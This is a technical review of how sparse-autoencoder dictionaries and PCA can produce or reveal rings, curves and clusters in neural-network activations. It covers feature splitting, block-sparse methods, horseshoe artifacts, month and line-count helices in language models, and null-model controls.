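### How orthogonal features become a block

Categories with subcategories can produce aligned atoms without any curve. Bricken and colleagues saw an atom for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) split in larger SAEs into atoms such as "digits in base64" and "letters in base64". Dorrell shows that the network could still have a general base64 feature, because an optimal dictionary can't contain an atom that is active only when another atom is also active.

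Suppose the network stores "base64", "digit" and "letter" as three orthogonal directions p, c₁ and c₂, each with strength 1. Digits in base64 have the activation p + c₁. Two separate atoms reconstruct it with an L1 penalty of 2, but a merged atom along p + c₁ has a penalty of only 1.41. The merged atom for letters points along p + c₂, so the two merged atoms have a cosine of 0.5 because they share p.

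With ten subcategories instead of two, the similarity matrix would contain a ten-by-ten square of 0.5s. The square would reflect a real relation between the subcategories, but all the features in the example are straight, mutually orthogonal directions.

The objective doesn't fully determine a dictionary, though. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of different sizes on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,000 atoms had matches in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 atoms. SAEs trained on different collections of text also shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for PCA. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew, as expected from splitting, but returned in still larger ones.

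This suggests that, at the SAE sizes researchers use, many atoms follow something stable in the activations. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger SAEs only split the data into finer pieces. But the merged atoms described above could also be stable, since SAEs with the same objective could make the same mergers.

### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Changing the type of SAE is a direct way to see how much of a pattern comes from the method. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, compared standard SAEs with one based on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses atoms one at a time:

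1. Take the dot product of the activation with every atom, and choose the atom with the largest.
2. Subtract that atom's contribution from the activation.
3. Repeat with whatever remains, until the remainder is small or the chosen number of steps is complete.

The activation (2, 1) has dot products of 2.2 and 2 with two closely aligned atoms, (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). A standard encoder computes both at once, so both atoms tend to fire and together overshoot the activation. Training can reduce this interference by moving the atoms apart. Matching pursuit selects (0.8, 0.6) and subtracts 2.2 times that atom, which leaves (0.24, −0.32). The dot product with (1, 0) is now only 0.24, so the two atoms can stay aligned without much interference.

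Costa and colleagues trained standard and matching-pursuit dictionaries on the final layers of four vision models: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. The cosines between atoms peaked sharply at zero in the standard dictionaries but spread broadly in the matching-pursuit ones, with many well away from zero. Both types were trained on the same activations, so neither the orthogonality of the standard atoms nor the coherence of the matching-pursuit atoms can be read directly as a property of the network.

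The two methods also differed in which atoms were active together. The matching-pursuit dictionaries were more coherent overall, but the atoms they used for any one input overlapped less. When Costa and colleagues allowed more active atoms, standard SAEs kept reusing similar sets, which produced strong diagonal blocks in the co-activation matrix. The matching-pursuit SAE used increasingly varied combinations. In a small language model trained on children's stories, the variety of its combinations rose and then fell.

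Matching pursuit reconstructed the vision activations better than the standard SAEs did at the same sparsity, which Costa and colleagues take as a sign that it finds features the standard SAEs can't. But matching pursuit also computes each code in several steps, and a more thorough search could improve reconstruction even with an incorrect dictionary.

The synthetic data came from a known two-level tree of 20 concepts. Even when all the true directions were orthogonal, standard SAEs aligned the atoms for child concepts with those for their parents. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct activations from nested parts of the dictionary, sometimes avoided this but gave sibling concepts negative cosine similarities. Matching pursuit exactly recovered the tree when siblings had a correlation of 0 or 0.3. At 0.9 it failed too, and tended to preserve the hierarchy rather than the correlations.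 Matching pursuit also suits this kind of tree, so its success on the synthetic data doesn't show which dictionary is right for DINOv2.

### Methods that look for groups

Some researchers respond to tiling with block sparsity, a form of structured sparsity in which the basic unit is a group of atoms rather than a single atom. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the code into blocks of b weights each and limits the number of active blocks. The weights inside an active block can take any value, including negative values.

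They propose three versions of this block-sparse featuriser (a featuriser is any method that breaks activations into parts). The simplest works as follows:

1. A linear map computes all the weights from the activation.
2. The length of each block is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.
3. The k longest blocks keep their weights, and all the others become zero.
4. The remaining weights multiply their atoms, and the sum is the reconstruction.

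The Grassmannian version also makes the atoms within each block orthogonal and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The group-lasso version shortens every block by a fixed amount instead of keeping exactly k of them. If that amount is 1, the block (3, 4) shrinks from length 5 to length 4 and becomes (2.4, 3.2).

Rotating a block's axes has no effect on sparsity because only the block's length matters. The activation (3, 3) from the earlier example has length 4.24 in its block whether or not an axis points along the diagonal, so there is no longer a reward for adding a diagonal atom.

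Fel and colleagues argue that block sparsity suits activations that are sums of points from a few low-dimensional curves or surfaces. Suppose each of these lies in its own subspace and is active with a fixed probability, independently of the others. If its position is uniformly distributed within a ball when active, and the noise is normally distributed, then the most probable code is the one that minimises

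½|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active blocks)

They present this model of activations as a hypothesis. Even if it is right, the shape inside each block has to be tested separately. Finding a good block doesn't show that it contains a curve, because a ball can also hold ordinary linear features that are active together.

Fel and colleagues tested recovery on synthetic sums of circles, spheres, doughnut-shaped surfaces and single directions. The three versions recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each component, close to the 99% recovered when the true answer was known. A TopK SAE recovered about 53%. Two other multi-dimensional methods recovered 71% and 38%, which rose to 85% and 88% after they changed the methods to fit the additive model.

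This shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. The gap to the SAE also seems to depend partly on the scoring, which matches each component to one unit of the featuriser. If an SAE's unit is a single atom, that unit can account for at most half the variance of a circle and a third of the variance of a sphere, however well the SAE's atoms jointly reconstruct the shape.

Real activations have no known answer to check against, so Fel and colleagues asked which method gives the shortest description. Naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while naming 30 active atoms out of 3,000 takes about 239 bits, although both codes use 30 weights. But a block code has less freedom to choose its atoms, so it should do well only if the atoms in a block are useful together. On the vision model DINOv3, it gave shorter descriptions than an SAE, and blocks of two to four dimensions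 gave the best results.

The comparison supports grouping over no grouping, but correlated linear features could also make groups useful. A more informative control would apply the same method to artificial data that has the same covariance as the DINOv3 activations but no curves.

A control of this kind is also important for their estimate that concepts in DINOv3 have about three dimensions. They measured the stable rank of each block, which is its total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction. The average levelled off near 3 even when blocks could have up to 16 dimensions. But 16 independent coordinates with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/16 have a stable rank of 3.4, so unequal variance within a block could account for much of the result.

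Fel and colleagues had a firmer reference point when they studied curve detectors in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, because they showed the model synthetic curves at known orientations. Individual neurons and SAE atoms responded only to narrow ranges of orientation, while one block was active at every orientation. As the curve rotated, the block's contribution traced a closed loop, and 89% of its variance came from patterns that repeated once, twice or three times per turn. The informative result is the concentration of variance in these three patterns, which they compare with a random baseline. The closed loop is unavoidable because a full turn returns the image to its starting point, and enough repeating patterns can describe any loop.

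Dalili and Mahdavi propose a similar method for language models that also learns how many dimensions each group needs. In Mistral 7B, 77 SAE atoms responded to the names of months, compared with 8 of their method's groups. The main group contained all twelve months as a ring in calendar order. In GPT-2, their method split features less than an SAE of similar size but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

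### When the curve is in the codes

Searching for atoms with high cosine similarity can miss a curve completely. Suppose an SAE reconstructs a circle from the four atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Neighbouring atoms are orthogonal and the other pairs point in opposite directions, so the search finds no groups of aligned atoms. The circle appears only in the codes, where the squares of the active weights add up to 1 for every point.

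In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe two ways an SAE can capture a curve. In global capture, a small, fixed group of atoms spans the space around the curve and reconstructs all of it. In local capture, or tiling, different atoms reconstruct different parts. They find that SAEs often fall between the two, which they call dilution, where many redundant atoms fire at each point and some are more selective than others.

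Atoms that jointly span a curve tend to be active together in the codes, while atoms that tile it tend not to be, because a point on one arc is not on another. An analyst who groups only positively correlated atoms could therefore split a tiled curve into pieces.

Bhalla and colleagues instead record whether each atom is active and fit an Ising model. The model gives each pair of atoms a coupling, which is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be, after accounting for the other pairs. In a synthetic test with known shapes in 128 dimensions and a dictionary of 512 atoms, strong couplings formed blocks that matched the true shapes, and the atoms in each block could reconstruct the corresponding shape.

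They applied the method to language-model SAEs and found both known and new curves. They conclude that similarity between atom directions, which Engels and colleagues used to find the GPT-2 rings, may not be enough to reveal a curve.

A strong coupling could still come from either two parts of one feature or two separate features that tend to occur in the same texts, such as "recipe" and "oven temperature". Distinguishing them requires looking at the joint distribution of the weights. This distribution fills a region if two features switch on together but vary independently in strength, whereas a true circle leaves the middle empty.

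### Blocks made by sorting

Noise can easily produce diagonal blocks, because analysts usually order the matrix by cluster before plotting it. Consider 100 atoms with no underlying groups, whose pairwise similarities are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Spectral clustering, a common method, divides items using the leading eigenvectors of their similarity matrix. In the simplest case, it puts atoms with positive entries in the first eigenvector into one group and the rest into another.

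The first eigenvector follows the strongest chance pattern in the noise. For a matrix of this size, its eigenvalue is about 2 × 0.1 × √100 = 2. Splitting the atoms by sign gives an average similarity of about 0.013 within the groups and −0.013 between them. The difference is small, but it is about nine standard errors, so an ordinary significance test on the sorted matrix would detect two groups that don't exist.

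Smaller groups look more convincing because each atom's largest similarity to the other 99 is typically about 0.25, even when the similarities are random. A method that places each atom next to its closest match will therefore put bright values beside the diagonal. Sorting all 100 atoms into many small clusters can turn these chance matches into a line of squares.

One remedy is to order the atoms using half the tokens, then plot the co-activations from the other half in that order. Chance blocks should then disappear. Cosines between atoms can't be split this way because there is only one dictionary, so a better comparison is a random matrix clustered and sorted in exactly the same way. (An SAE trained from a different starting point could also help if its atoms can be matched to the original ones.) Neither the token split nor the random-matrix comparison rules out blocks caused by merged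 atoms or anisotropy, since those are not sampling noise.

### Holes made by selecting tokens

To study a cluster of atoms, an analyst may keep only the tokens on which at least one of them fires and reconstruct the activations from that cluster alone. This can put a hole in a filled cloud. An example is the earlier round cloud of two independent, normally distributed features, each now with mean 0 and variance 1. Many atoms point in all directions around the plane, and each fires if the activation's projection onto its direction exceeds 2.

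Points closer than 2 to the centre can't activate any atom. They make up 86% of the cloud, and the analyst discards all of them. Of the remaining points, 90% lie between 2 and 2.93 from the centre, so a plot of them would show a fairly thin ring even without rescaling.

Using fewer atoms changes the shape of the hole. For example, four atoms along the axes with a threshold of 1 remove a square containing 47% of the points. Lowering the threshold shrinks the hole, so the effect is strongest for SAEs whose atoms fire rarely.

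The simplest way to check whether selection created the hole in the ring is to plot the discarded tokens' raw activations in the same plane and see whether they fill the middle. The tokens added back should be ones on which the feature is present by an independent criterion, such as a word list. Other discarded tokens may be about unrelated subjects, and their activations would project near the centre even if the feature really were a ring. Selection also cannot arrange labels in a meaningful order around the ring, so an ordered ring needs a further explanation.

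### The lobes in a language-model dictionary

Atoms that help reconstruct the same activations tend to fire together and point in similar directions. Suppose an encoder projects pure noise onto each atom's direction, and an atom fires whenever its projection is positive. Each atom fires on half the inputs. Two orthogonal atoms fire together on a quarter of the inputs, while two atoms with a cosine of 0.5 fire together on a third. This link between firing together and pointing in similar directions follows from geometry alone, and it gets stronger relative to chance as the thresholds rise.

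Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) made one of the best-known claims about SAE geometry in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They found "lobes", named by analogy with regions of the brain, in a dictionary of about 16,000 atoms for Gemma-2-2b. They counted how often pairs of atoms fired within the same 256-token stretch of text, using 50,000 documents, and clustered the atoms using only these counts. With two clusters, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Atoms in the same cluster also tended to have similar directions.

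Li and colleagues tested this agreement between atoms' use and their direction in two ways. One test compared clusters based on use with clusters based on cosine similarity, and the agreement was 954 standard deviations above a null model that shuffled the cluster labels. The other trained a classifier to predict an atom's lobe from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy with random unit vectors in place of the atoms.

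Comparisons with these null models show that use and direction are related, but not that the relation goes beyond what any SAE would produce. Shuffling labels or randomising directions destroys the ordinary link between an atom's direction and the inputs it helps to reconstruct. The number of standard deviations is also a poor guide to how strong the relation is, since with thousands of atoms even a weak relation would be many standard deviations from zero.

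The noise example can't be the whole explanation, because it concerns atoms that fire on the same token, whereas Li and colleagues counted atoms that fired anywhere in the same 256 tokens. Shared subject matter is a more likely explanation. If all activations in computer code contain a common component, an SAE can reduce its penalty by merging that component into the atoms for individual code features, as it merged "base64" into its subcategories. The merged atoms would then have similar directions and occur in the same documents.

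On this account, the lobes reflect a real difference between code and prose in the network, but a single linear feature for "code" could produce that difference alone. One could test this by subtracting the mean activation of each type of document, training a new SAE and repeating the comparison. If the lobes remained, explaining them would require more than one shared direction per subject.

### Dictionaries from random networks

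Another control is to train the SAE on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model:

- Models as they were before any training.
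- Models in which every weight matrix was replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance.
- Models with the same replacement everywhere except in the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

As a further control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every occurrence of every token, which removed all information about the text.

A language model described what activated each atom. To test each description, the model used it to pick out correctly marked tokens in new examples. In the larger models, descriptions of atoms from random networks often scored about as well as those from trained networks. With fresh random vectors, the scores fell to near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained networks with similar accuracy in many settings.

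Random networks can produce interpretable atoms because their input is already structured. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and enters the network as the same vector each time, unless the experimenter deliberately changes it. Random layers may preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to recover it. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers could make the activations sparser. They show in a toy model that both effects are possible, but don't determine which occurs in Pythia.

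Atoms from random networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth, while atoms from trained networks fired on a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. An average interpretability score hides this difference because a description like "fires on the word *river*" is easy to test.

Other comparisons have found clearer gaps between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues could tell trained one-layer models from random ones by the same kind of score, and that a study of chess-playing models found much more meaningful structure after training. They suggest that chess differs because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way a word is.

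These scores measure whether people can describe individual atoms, not how the atoms are arranged, but random networks would still be a useful control for arrangement. A random transformer still processes documents in which code tokens occur with other code tokens, and its attention layers mix vectors from the same document. If its SAE also had lobes that agreed in use and direction, the text and the architecture would be enough to explain them. If the agreement were much weaker than in Gemma, training must have contributed. Either result would be more informative than a comparison with random unit vectors, because both dictionaries would have gone through the same sparsity penalty, clustering and sorting.

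## How correlated data produce rings and curves in principal components

If a set of items has an order, and items close together in that order are more alike than items far apart, PCA usually arranges them in a ring or an arch. Months, years, numbers and places all have this property in ordinary text. Rings and curves can therefore also appear without a sparse autoencoder, a normalisation layer or any whitening.

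### Why a cyclic order gives a ring

Suppose seven items stand in a circle, and the similarity of any two, measured by their dot product, depends only on the number of steps between them. The similarity is 1 for an item with itself, 0.5 at one step, 0.2 at two steps and 0.1 at three, the greatest possible separation.

PCA on these items amounts to finding the eigenvectors of their 7×7 similarity table. An eigenvector is a list of seven numbers that, when multiplied by the table, gives the same list scaled by a constant, the eigenvalue. The list gives the items' positions along one component, and the eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along it.

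For this kind of table, the eigenvectors are waves. Give item j the number cos(jθ), where θ is a whole number of sevenths of a full turn. Applying the table replaces each item's number with a weighted sum of all seven, using the similarities as weights. The two items d steps away on either side have the same weight, and their numbers add up to

cos((j + d)θ) + cos((j − d)θ) = 2 cos(dθ) cos(jθ)

This is the item's own number times a constant that is the same for every item. The whole sum is therefore λ cos(jθ), with

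λ = 1 + 2 × (0.5 cos θ + 0.2 cos 2θ + 0.1 cos 3θ)

The same argument works for sin(jθ) and gives the same λ. The components therefore come in pairs with equal variance, and plotting the sine against the cosine puts the items on a circle.

| Waves per circuit | Eigenvalue | Share of the centred variance held by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all items equal) | 2.60 | none, because centring removes it |
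| 1 | 1.35 | 61.6% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 24.6% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 13.8% |

The first pair places the seven items in order around a ring, and this plane holds about 62% of the variance. The right comparison is 33%, not zero. If every pair of different items had the same similarity, all six remaining eigenvalues would be equal, so any two components would hold a third of the variance. (Whitening the seven items would have the same effect and erase the ring.)

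The order of items around the ring depends on which items are most alike. If items two steps apart were the most similar, the leading pair of principal components would still form a circle, but those items would be next to each other on it.

The same mathematics appears in the physics of crystals. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Su-Chan Park, 2024) relates the principal components of systems on a regular lattice to waves on that lattice. It relates the eigenvalues to a Fourier transform, which measures how much of each wave the data contain.

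Straight features alone can produce a ring of this kind. Suppose there are seven orthogonal directions, each a feature that is either on or off. The first item has features 1 and 2, the second has features 2 and 3, and so on until the seventh, which has features 7 and 1. Neighbours share one of their two features and other pairs share none, so the rescaled similarities are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The ring plane holds 65% of the variance, slightly more than before.

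### Why an open order gives a horseshoe

When data follow an order with two ends, as years and numbers do, the first principal component usually changes steadily from one end to the other, while the second is high at both ends and low in the middle. Plotting the two components against each other gives an arch, which statisticians call a horseshoe.

The arch appears because the two ends of the data are too close together for the points to lie on a straight line. When a point takes random steps in a space with hundreds of dimensions, the first and second halves of its walk are almost orthogonal, like most pairs of random directions in such a space. If each half covers a distance of 1, the start and end are about 1.41 apart, instead of the 2 they would be on a straight line, and the start, midpoint and end form nearly a right angle.

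For a long random walk, the principal components are close to cos(πt), cos(2πt), cos(3πt) and so on, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The first three account for about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, the second component is a quadratic function of the first, so plotting the second against the first gives a parabola even though every step was random. Rescaling by a normalisation layer can also create an arch, but a random walk produces one without it.

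The effect is well known in statistics. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed 2005 votes in the US House of Representatives using multidimensional scaling, which places items in a few dimensions so that the distances between them match the data as closely as possible. They showed that horseshoes arise when the items have a hidden order but the data contain only local information about it.

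A similarity that falls exponentially with distance gives only local information. Pairs of items at distances of 1, 5 and 10 have similarities of 0.37, 0.007 and 0.00005, so the last two pairs look about equally unrelated even though one is twice as far apart as the other. The horseshoe still puts the items in the right order, but it would be a mistake to treat its second dimension as a second property of the items.

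Shinn (2023) found a similar problem in neuroscience and called the resulting patterns "phantom oscillations". If recordings change smoothly over time or space, their principal components can oscillate even when nothing in the data does. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't catch this, since the held-out data are just as smooth. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that PCA optimises for particular statistical properties of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

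### Months, years and places in text

Language has the symmetry that this argument needs. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, begin with word embeddings such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from co-occurrence. With enough dimensions, training brings the dot product of two words' vectors close to

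M = (P − Q) / ½(P + Q)

where P is how often the two words occur together and Q is how often they would do so by chance. A pair that occurs together twice as often as chance has M = 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67.

Karkada and colleagues measured M in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. For two months, it depended mostly on the number of months between them and fell roughly exponentially as that number grew. This is the seven-item table again, with twelve items. (The exponential fit fails for a month paired with itself, but that shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount and leaves the components in the same order.)

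They prove that if M depends only on separation, words evenly spaced around a cycle have sine and cosine components, whatever the exact fall-off. For an exponential fall-off they also derive the size of each wave. The variance of the nth pair is proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ is the distance over which co-occurrence falls, measured in half-cycles. Slow waves therefore always come first. The first two components draw the months as a ring. The third is a wave that repeats twice a year, so the ring becomes a saddle when plotted in three dimensions.

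For embeddings of years, the theory predicts an open curve made of waves that don't fit a whole number of times into the range of years. Plotting any two of the principal components against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the looping figure that appears when horizontal and vertical positions oscillate at different rates. The Wikipedia embeddings show such curves, with kinks around the two world wars. Wikipedia has unusually many articles about those years, which breaks the theory's main assumption that co-occurrence depends only on the gap between two dates. The kinks are good evidence for the theory because they appear where that assumption fails.

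Places have two coordinates instead of one. Karkada and colleagues built a model in which the co-occurrence of two US states depends only on the distance between their centres. The model's leading components vary slowly across the map, and those of real embeddings look similar.

This could also explain why earlier studies found that linear probes can read dates and city coordinates from a language model's activations. A sum of waves can approximate a coordinate such as the year, so a probe can recover it by adding the components in the right proportions. The theory's bound on the squared error halves with twice as many components for years, and with four times as many for places. A successful linear probe for the year is therefore weak evidence that the network has a single straight "year" direction.

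The proofs apply to word embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues found the same shapes in Gemma 2 2B. In both kinds of model, "May" sits off the ring of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, adding "The month of the year is" before each month largely corrects this.

Two details count slightly against the theory. It usually mispredicts the absolute size of the waves, although it predicts their frequencies and relative sizes well. For the US states in Gemma, the first component separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, so the researchers left it out.

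### Why the ring survives when months never appear together

One test of this theory is to remove the sentences that mention two different months. Karkada and colleagues simulated this by setting every pair of months in the co-occurrence table to the value expected by chance. When they computed new embeddings from the edited table, the months still formed a ring in calendar order.

This is still consistent with a data-based explanation, because the information was also present elsewhere in the table. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Thousands of words vary with the seasons in this way, and the edit changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries.

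The embeddings recover the ring because they compress the table into 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, which is only enough to reproduce its strongest patterns. The seasonal pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, and changing a fixed number of entries hardly affects it. With one dimension per word, the embeddings could in principle reproduce the edited entries too and lose the ring.

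To test this explanation, Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings for the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the co-occurrences between months. The months formed a ring in the right order, but they did not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The researchers didn't retrain a language model on edited text, so the result is direct evidence only for word embeddings. But it suggests that deleting the most obvious sentences is a poor way to rule out correlations in the data.

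### When a network keeps the ring and when it drops it

Not every network trained on correlated data learns a ring. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress and rebuild twelve features with cyclic correlations. Elhage and colleagues used the same kind of network in their toy model, which arranged five uncorrelated features in a pentagon.

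With fewer than six dimensions for the twelve features, the network arranged them in the ring that PCA would find. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, where a ReLU can remove the interference. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own orthogonal direction and there was no ring, although the correlations in the data were the same in all three cases.

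Prieto and colleagues explain the ring by noting that interference, which adds noise in the standard account of superposition, can help when features are correlated. If "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, overlap between their directions makes "December" contribute to the reconstruction of "Christmas", which is usually correct.

The arrangement that follows the correlations also needs smaller weights. Keeping 10,000 features separate with a ReLU takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, since each feature's vector has a length of about one. Projecting the features onto 1,000 principal components takes a total squared weight of only 1,000. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours this arrangement.

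They found this in real text too. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million Wikipedia passages and trained autoencoders on these records. With 200 dimensions, the learned word vectors clustered by meaning. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them.

PCA on the raw records for the twelve month words gave a ring without any network. The autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions also gave a ring, but it was preserving a shape already in its input.

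Correlation may not explain every ring or curve. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that indicate whether something is present from features that encode a value, and use the value-encoding features to explain structured representations that appear even when features are uncorrelated.

### A curve that a language model uses

The number of characters in a line of text is a value of this kind. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a language model needs the number of characters since the last break to predict the next one. Tokens vary in length, and the input doesn't include a character count.

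Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, represents counts. They averaged its activations near the start of the network for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve, like a helix, in the first three. A linear probe predicted the count very well (R² = 0.985), so the probe alone would have suggested a straight line.

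The curve is also rippled, meaning that as two counts move apart, the cosine between their average activations falls below zero and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as the best way to fit many distinct values into a few dimensions. Ideally, each count would be similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to all the others, but that takes far more than six dimensions.

Their toy example places the values around a circle and keeps only the top five eigenvectors of the ideal similarity table. No other five-dimensional arrangement matches that table more closely in squared error. If the ideal similarity is limited to very close neighbours, the slow waves all have nearly equal eigenvalues, and the five eigenvectors are the constant and the first two pairs of waves. The similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is then

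(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This is 1 at 0°, 0 at 72°, about −0.25 at 105°, 0 again at 144° and 0.2 at 180°. The ripples remain because the faster waves that would have cancelled them are missing.

Gurnee and colleagues got the same result by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its nearest neighbours in the order and repelled by the rest. In three dimensions, the points settled into a curve like the seam of a baseball. Others have seen similar shapes in models' representations of colours, dates and years.

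Word embeddings and Claude's character counts therefore produce similar curves for different reasons. The similarities between months come from the text, while those between counts seem to reflect the need to tell nearby counts apart, and PCA turns both patterns of similarity into waves. The curves are real features of the activations, and several strong components rule out a single straight direction. But the shape of the curves alone doesn't show whether the network developed a special non-linear code or just preserved correlations in its data.

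Evidence that a curve is a code has to come from how the network builds and uses it. In Claude, several attention heads in the first layer each write almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added. Later heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and a curve is clearly better than a straight line for this comparison. If counts and widths lay on straight lines, the dot product of count 45 and width 50 would be proportional to 45 × 50, so it would grow with either number and have no peak where the two are close. On a circle, the dot product is largest when the angles match, and rotating one curve moves that peak to a chosen gap between count and width.

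The heads do something close to this. Before their weights act, the directions for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the cosine is close to 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count, which signals that the end of the line is near. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different count, and this could change whether Claude broke a line.

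### Whether the model needs the helix

Gurnee and colleagues tested this more directly by deleting the leading count components from Claude's activations. The deletion had a large effect only when the correct next token was a line break. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, whose average activations for each count also form a helix-like curve.

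Deleting the top three count components at layer 5 raised the model's average error in placing line breaks from 7.6 to 22.5 characters in text wrapped at 150 characters. Deleting three random directions made almost no difference.

This control is fairly weak because Llama's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so three random directions hold on average only about 0.07% of the variance, probably much less than the count components do. Deleting three other directions with the same variance as the count components would be a fairer comparison. The Claude result makes general damage to the model a less likely explanation, because such damage should have affected other tokens as well.

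Both experiments show that the models use information in the count subspace, but they don't show that the helix matters. Todd and colleagues tested whether it does by fitting an ideal helix to the activations with linear probes, then deleting its three directions. This had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, the range they used to fit the helix, but errors grew on longer lines.

They also trained small additions to the model that pushed its count activations towards a chosen shape, without training it on line breaks directly. The table gives the average error over all line widths up to 300 characters.

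| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Direct prediction of the count by a linear probe | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced points on a straight line | 8.4 |
| Ideal helix in three random directions | 10.6 |
| Correct line breaks (ordinary training) | 4.6 |

The helix was the best of the geometric targets, but a straight line gave most of the improvement. This suggests that the model benefited mainly from a clearer count and only a little from the helix. Copying the improved helix back into the original model reduced its error only to 12.9, so much of the benefit came from changes elsewhere in the activations.

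Months also show why finding a shape doesn't establish how a model uses it. Engels and colleagues found a ring of months in Llama 3 8B. But according to work by Feucht and colleagues, which Todd and colleagues build on, Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is four months after June?" by computing the sum with waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 units, as it does for ordinary addition. The ring may still help the model identify the starting month, but the model doesn't seem to use it to add.

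## Null models and what each one rules out

To judge a ring or a cluster, a researcher needs to know how strong the same pattern would be without the claimed structure. A null model provides this comparison through artificial or shuffled data that keep some properties of the activations and destroy others. The researcher runs the whole analysis on many null datasets and counts how often the result is at least as strong as the real one. If this happens in 4 of 999 null datasets, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005.

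A low p-value suggests that the properties the null keeps are not enough to produce the pattern, but it doesn't show which of the properties it removes is responsible. The table lists six nulls, roughly from weak to strong.

| Null | Keeps | Destroys | Explanation that a pass excludes | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Every activation | The link between activations and labels | A chance match with the labels | Any confound that differs between the labels |
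| Coordinates permuted separately in each condition | Distances within a condition | Directions shared between conditions | Unrelated directions lining up by chance | A dominant coordinate that differs between conditions |
| Each coordinate shuffled across inputs | Each coordinate's mean and variance | Correlations between coordinates | A shared offset or separate outlier coordinates | Any correlation between coordinates |
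| Untrained network | The text and the architecture | Everything learned | Text and architecture without training | Learned anisotropy and ordinary linear features |
| Random vectors with the same mean and covariance | Offset, outliers and correlations between coordinates | Clusters, holes, curves and sparsity | Anisotropy | Sparse linear features and similarities between inputs |
| Random dictionary with the same spectrum and sparsity | The atoms' spread over directions, and how often and how strongly each fires | Specific alignments and joint firing | Coherence from anisotropy, and chance co-activation | Merging and tiling during SAE training |

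The ranking is only approximate. Random vectors can match the covariance that training produces, which an untrained network lacks, but only the untrained network processes real text.

### Shuffled labels, permuted coordinates and untrained networks

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used the first two nulls in the table. They gave language models a game with four made-up words, each with "left" or "right" as its correct answer. From time to time, all the correct answers swapped without warning. A model that inferred the swap could answer correctly for the other words after a single mistake. Zeng and Wang sorted the activations into eight conditions by hidden context, response and outcome.

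One null model is a linear classifier retrained on the same activations with shuffled labels. Its accuracy shows how well a classifier can do by chance with that number of points and dimensions.

The other null was for their parallelism score, which is 1 if the step from one context to the other points in the same direction whatever the response and outcome. They shuffled the coordinates, using the same new order for every trial in a condition but a different order for each condition. For example, (5, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 0) might become (0, 5, 1) and (0, 4, 1). The distance between the two trials is still 1, but the direction of their difference no longer matches that in the other conditions.

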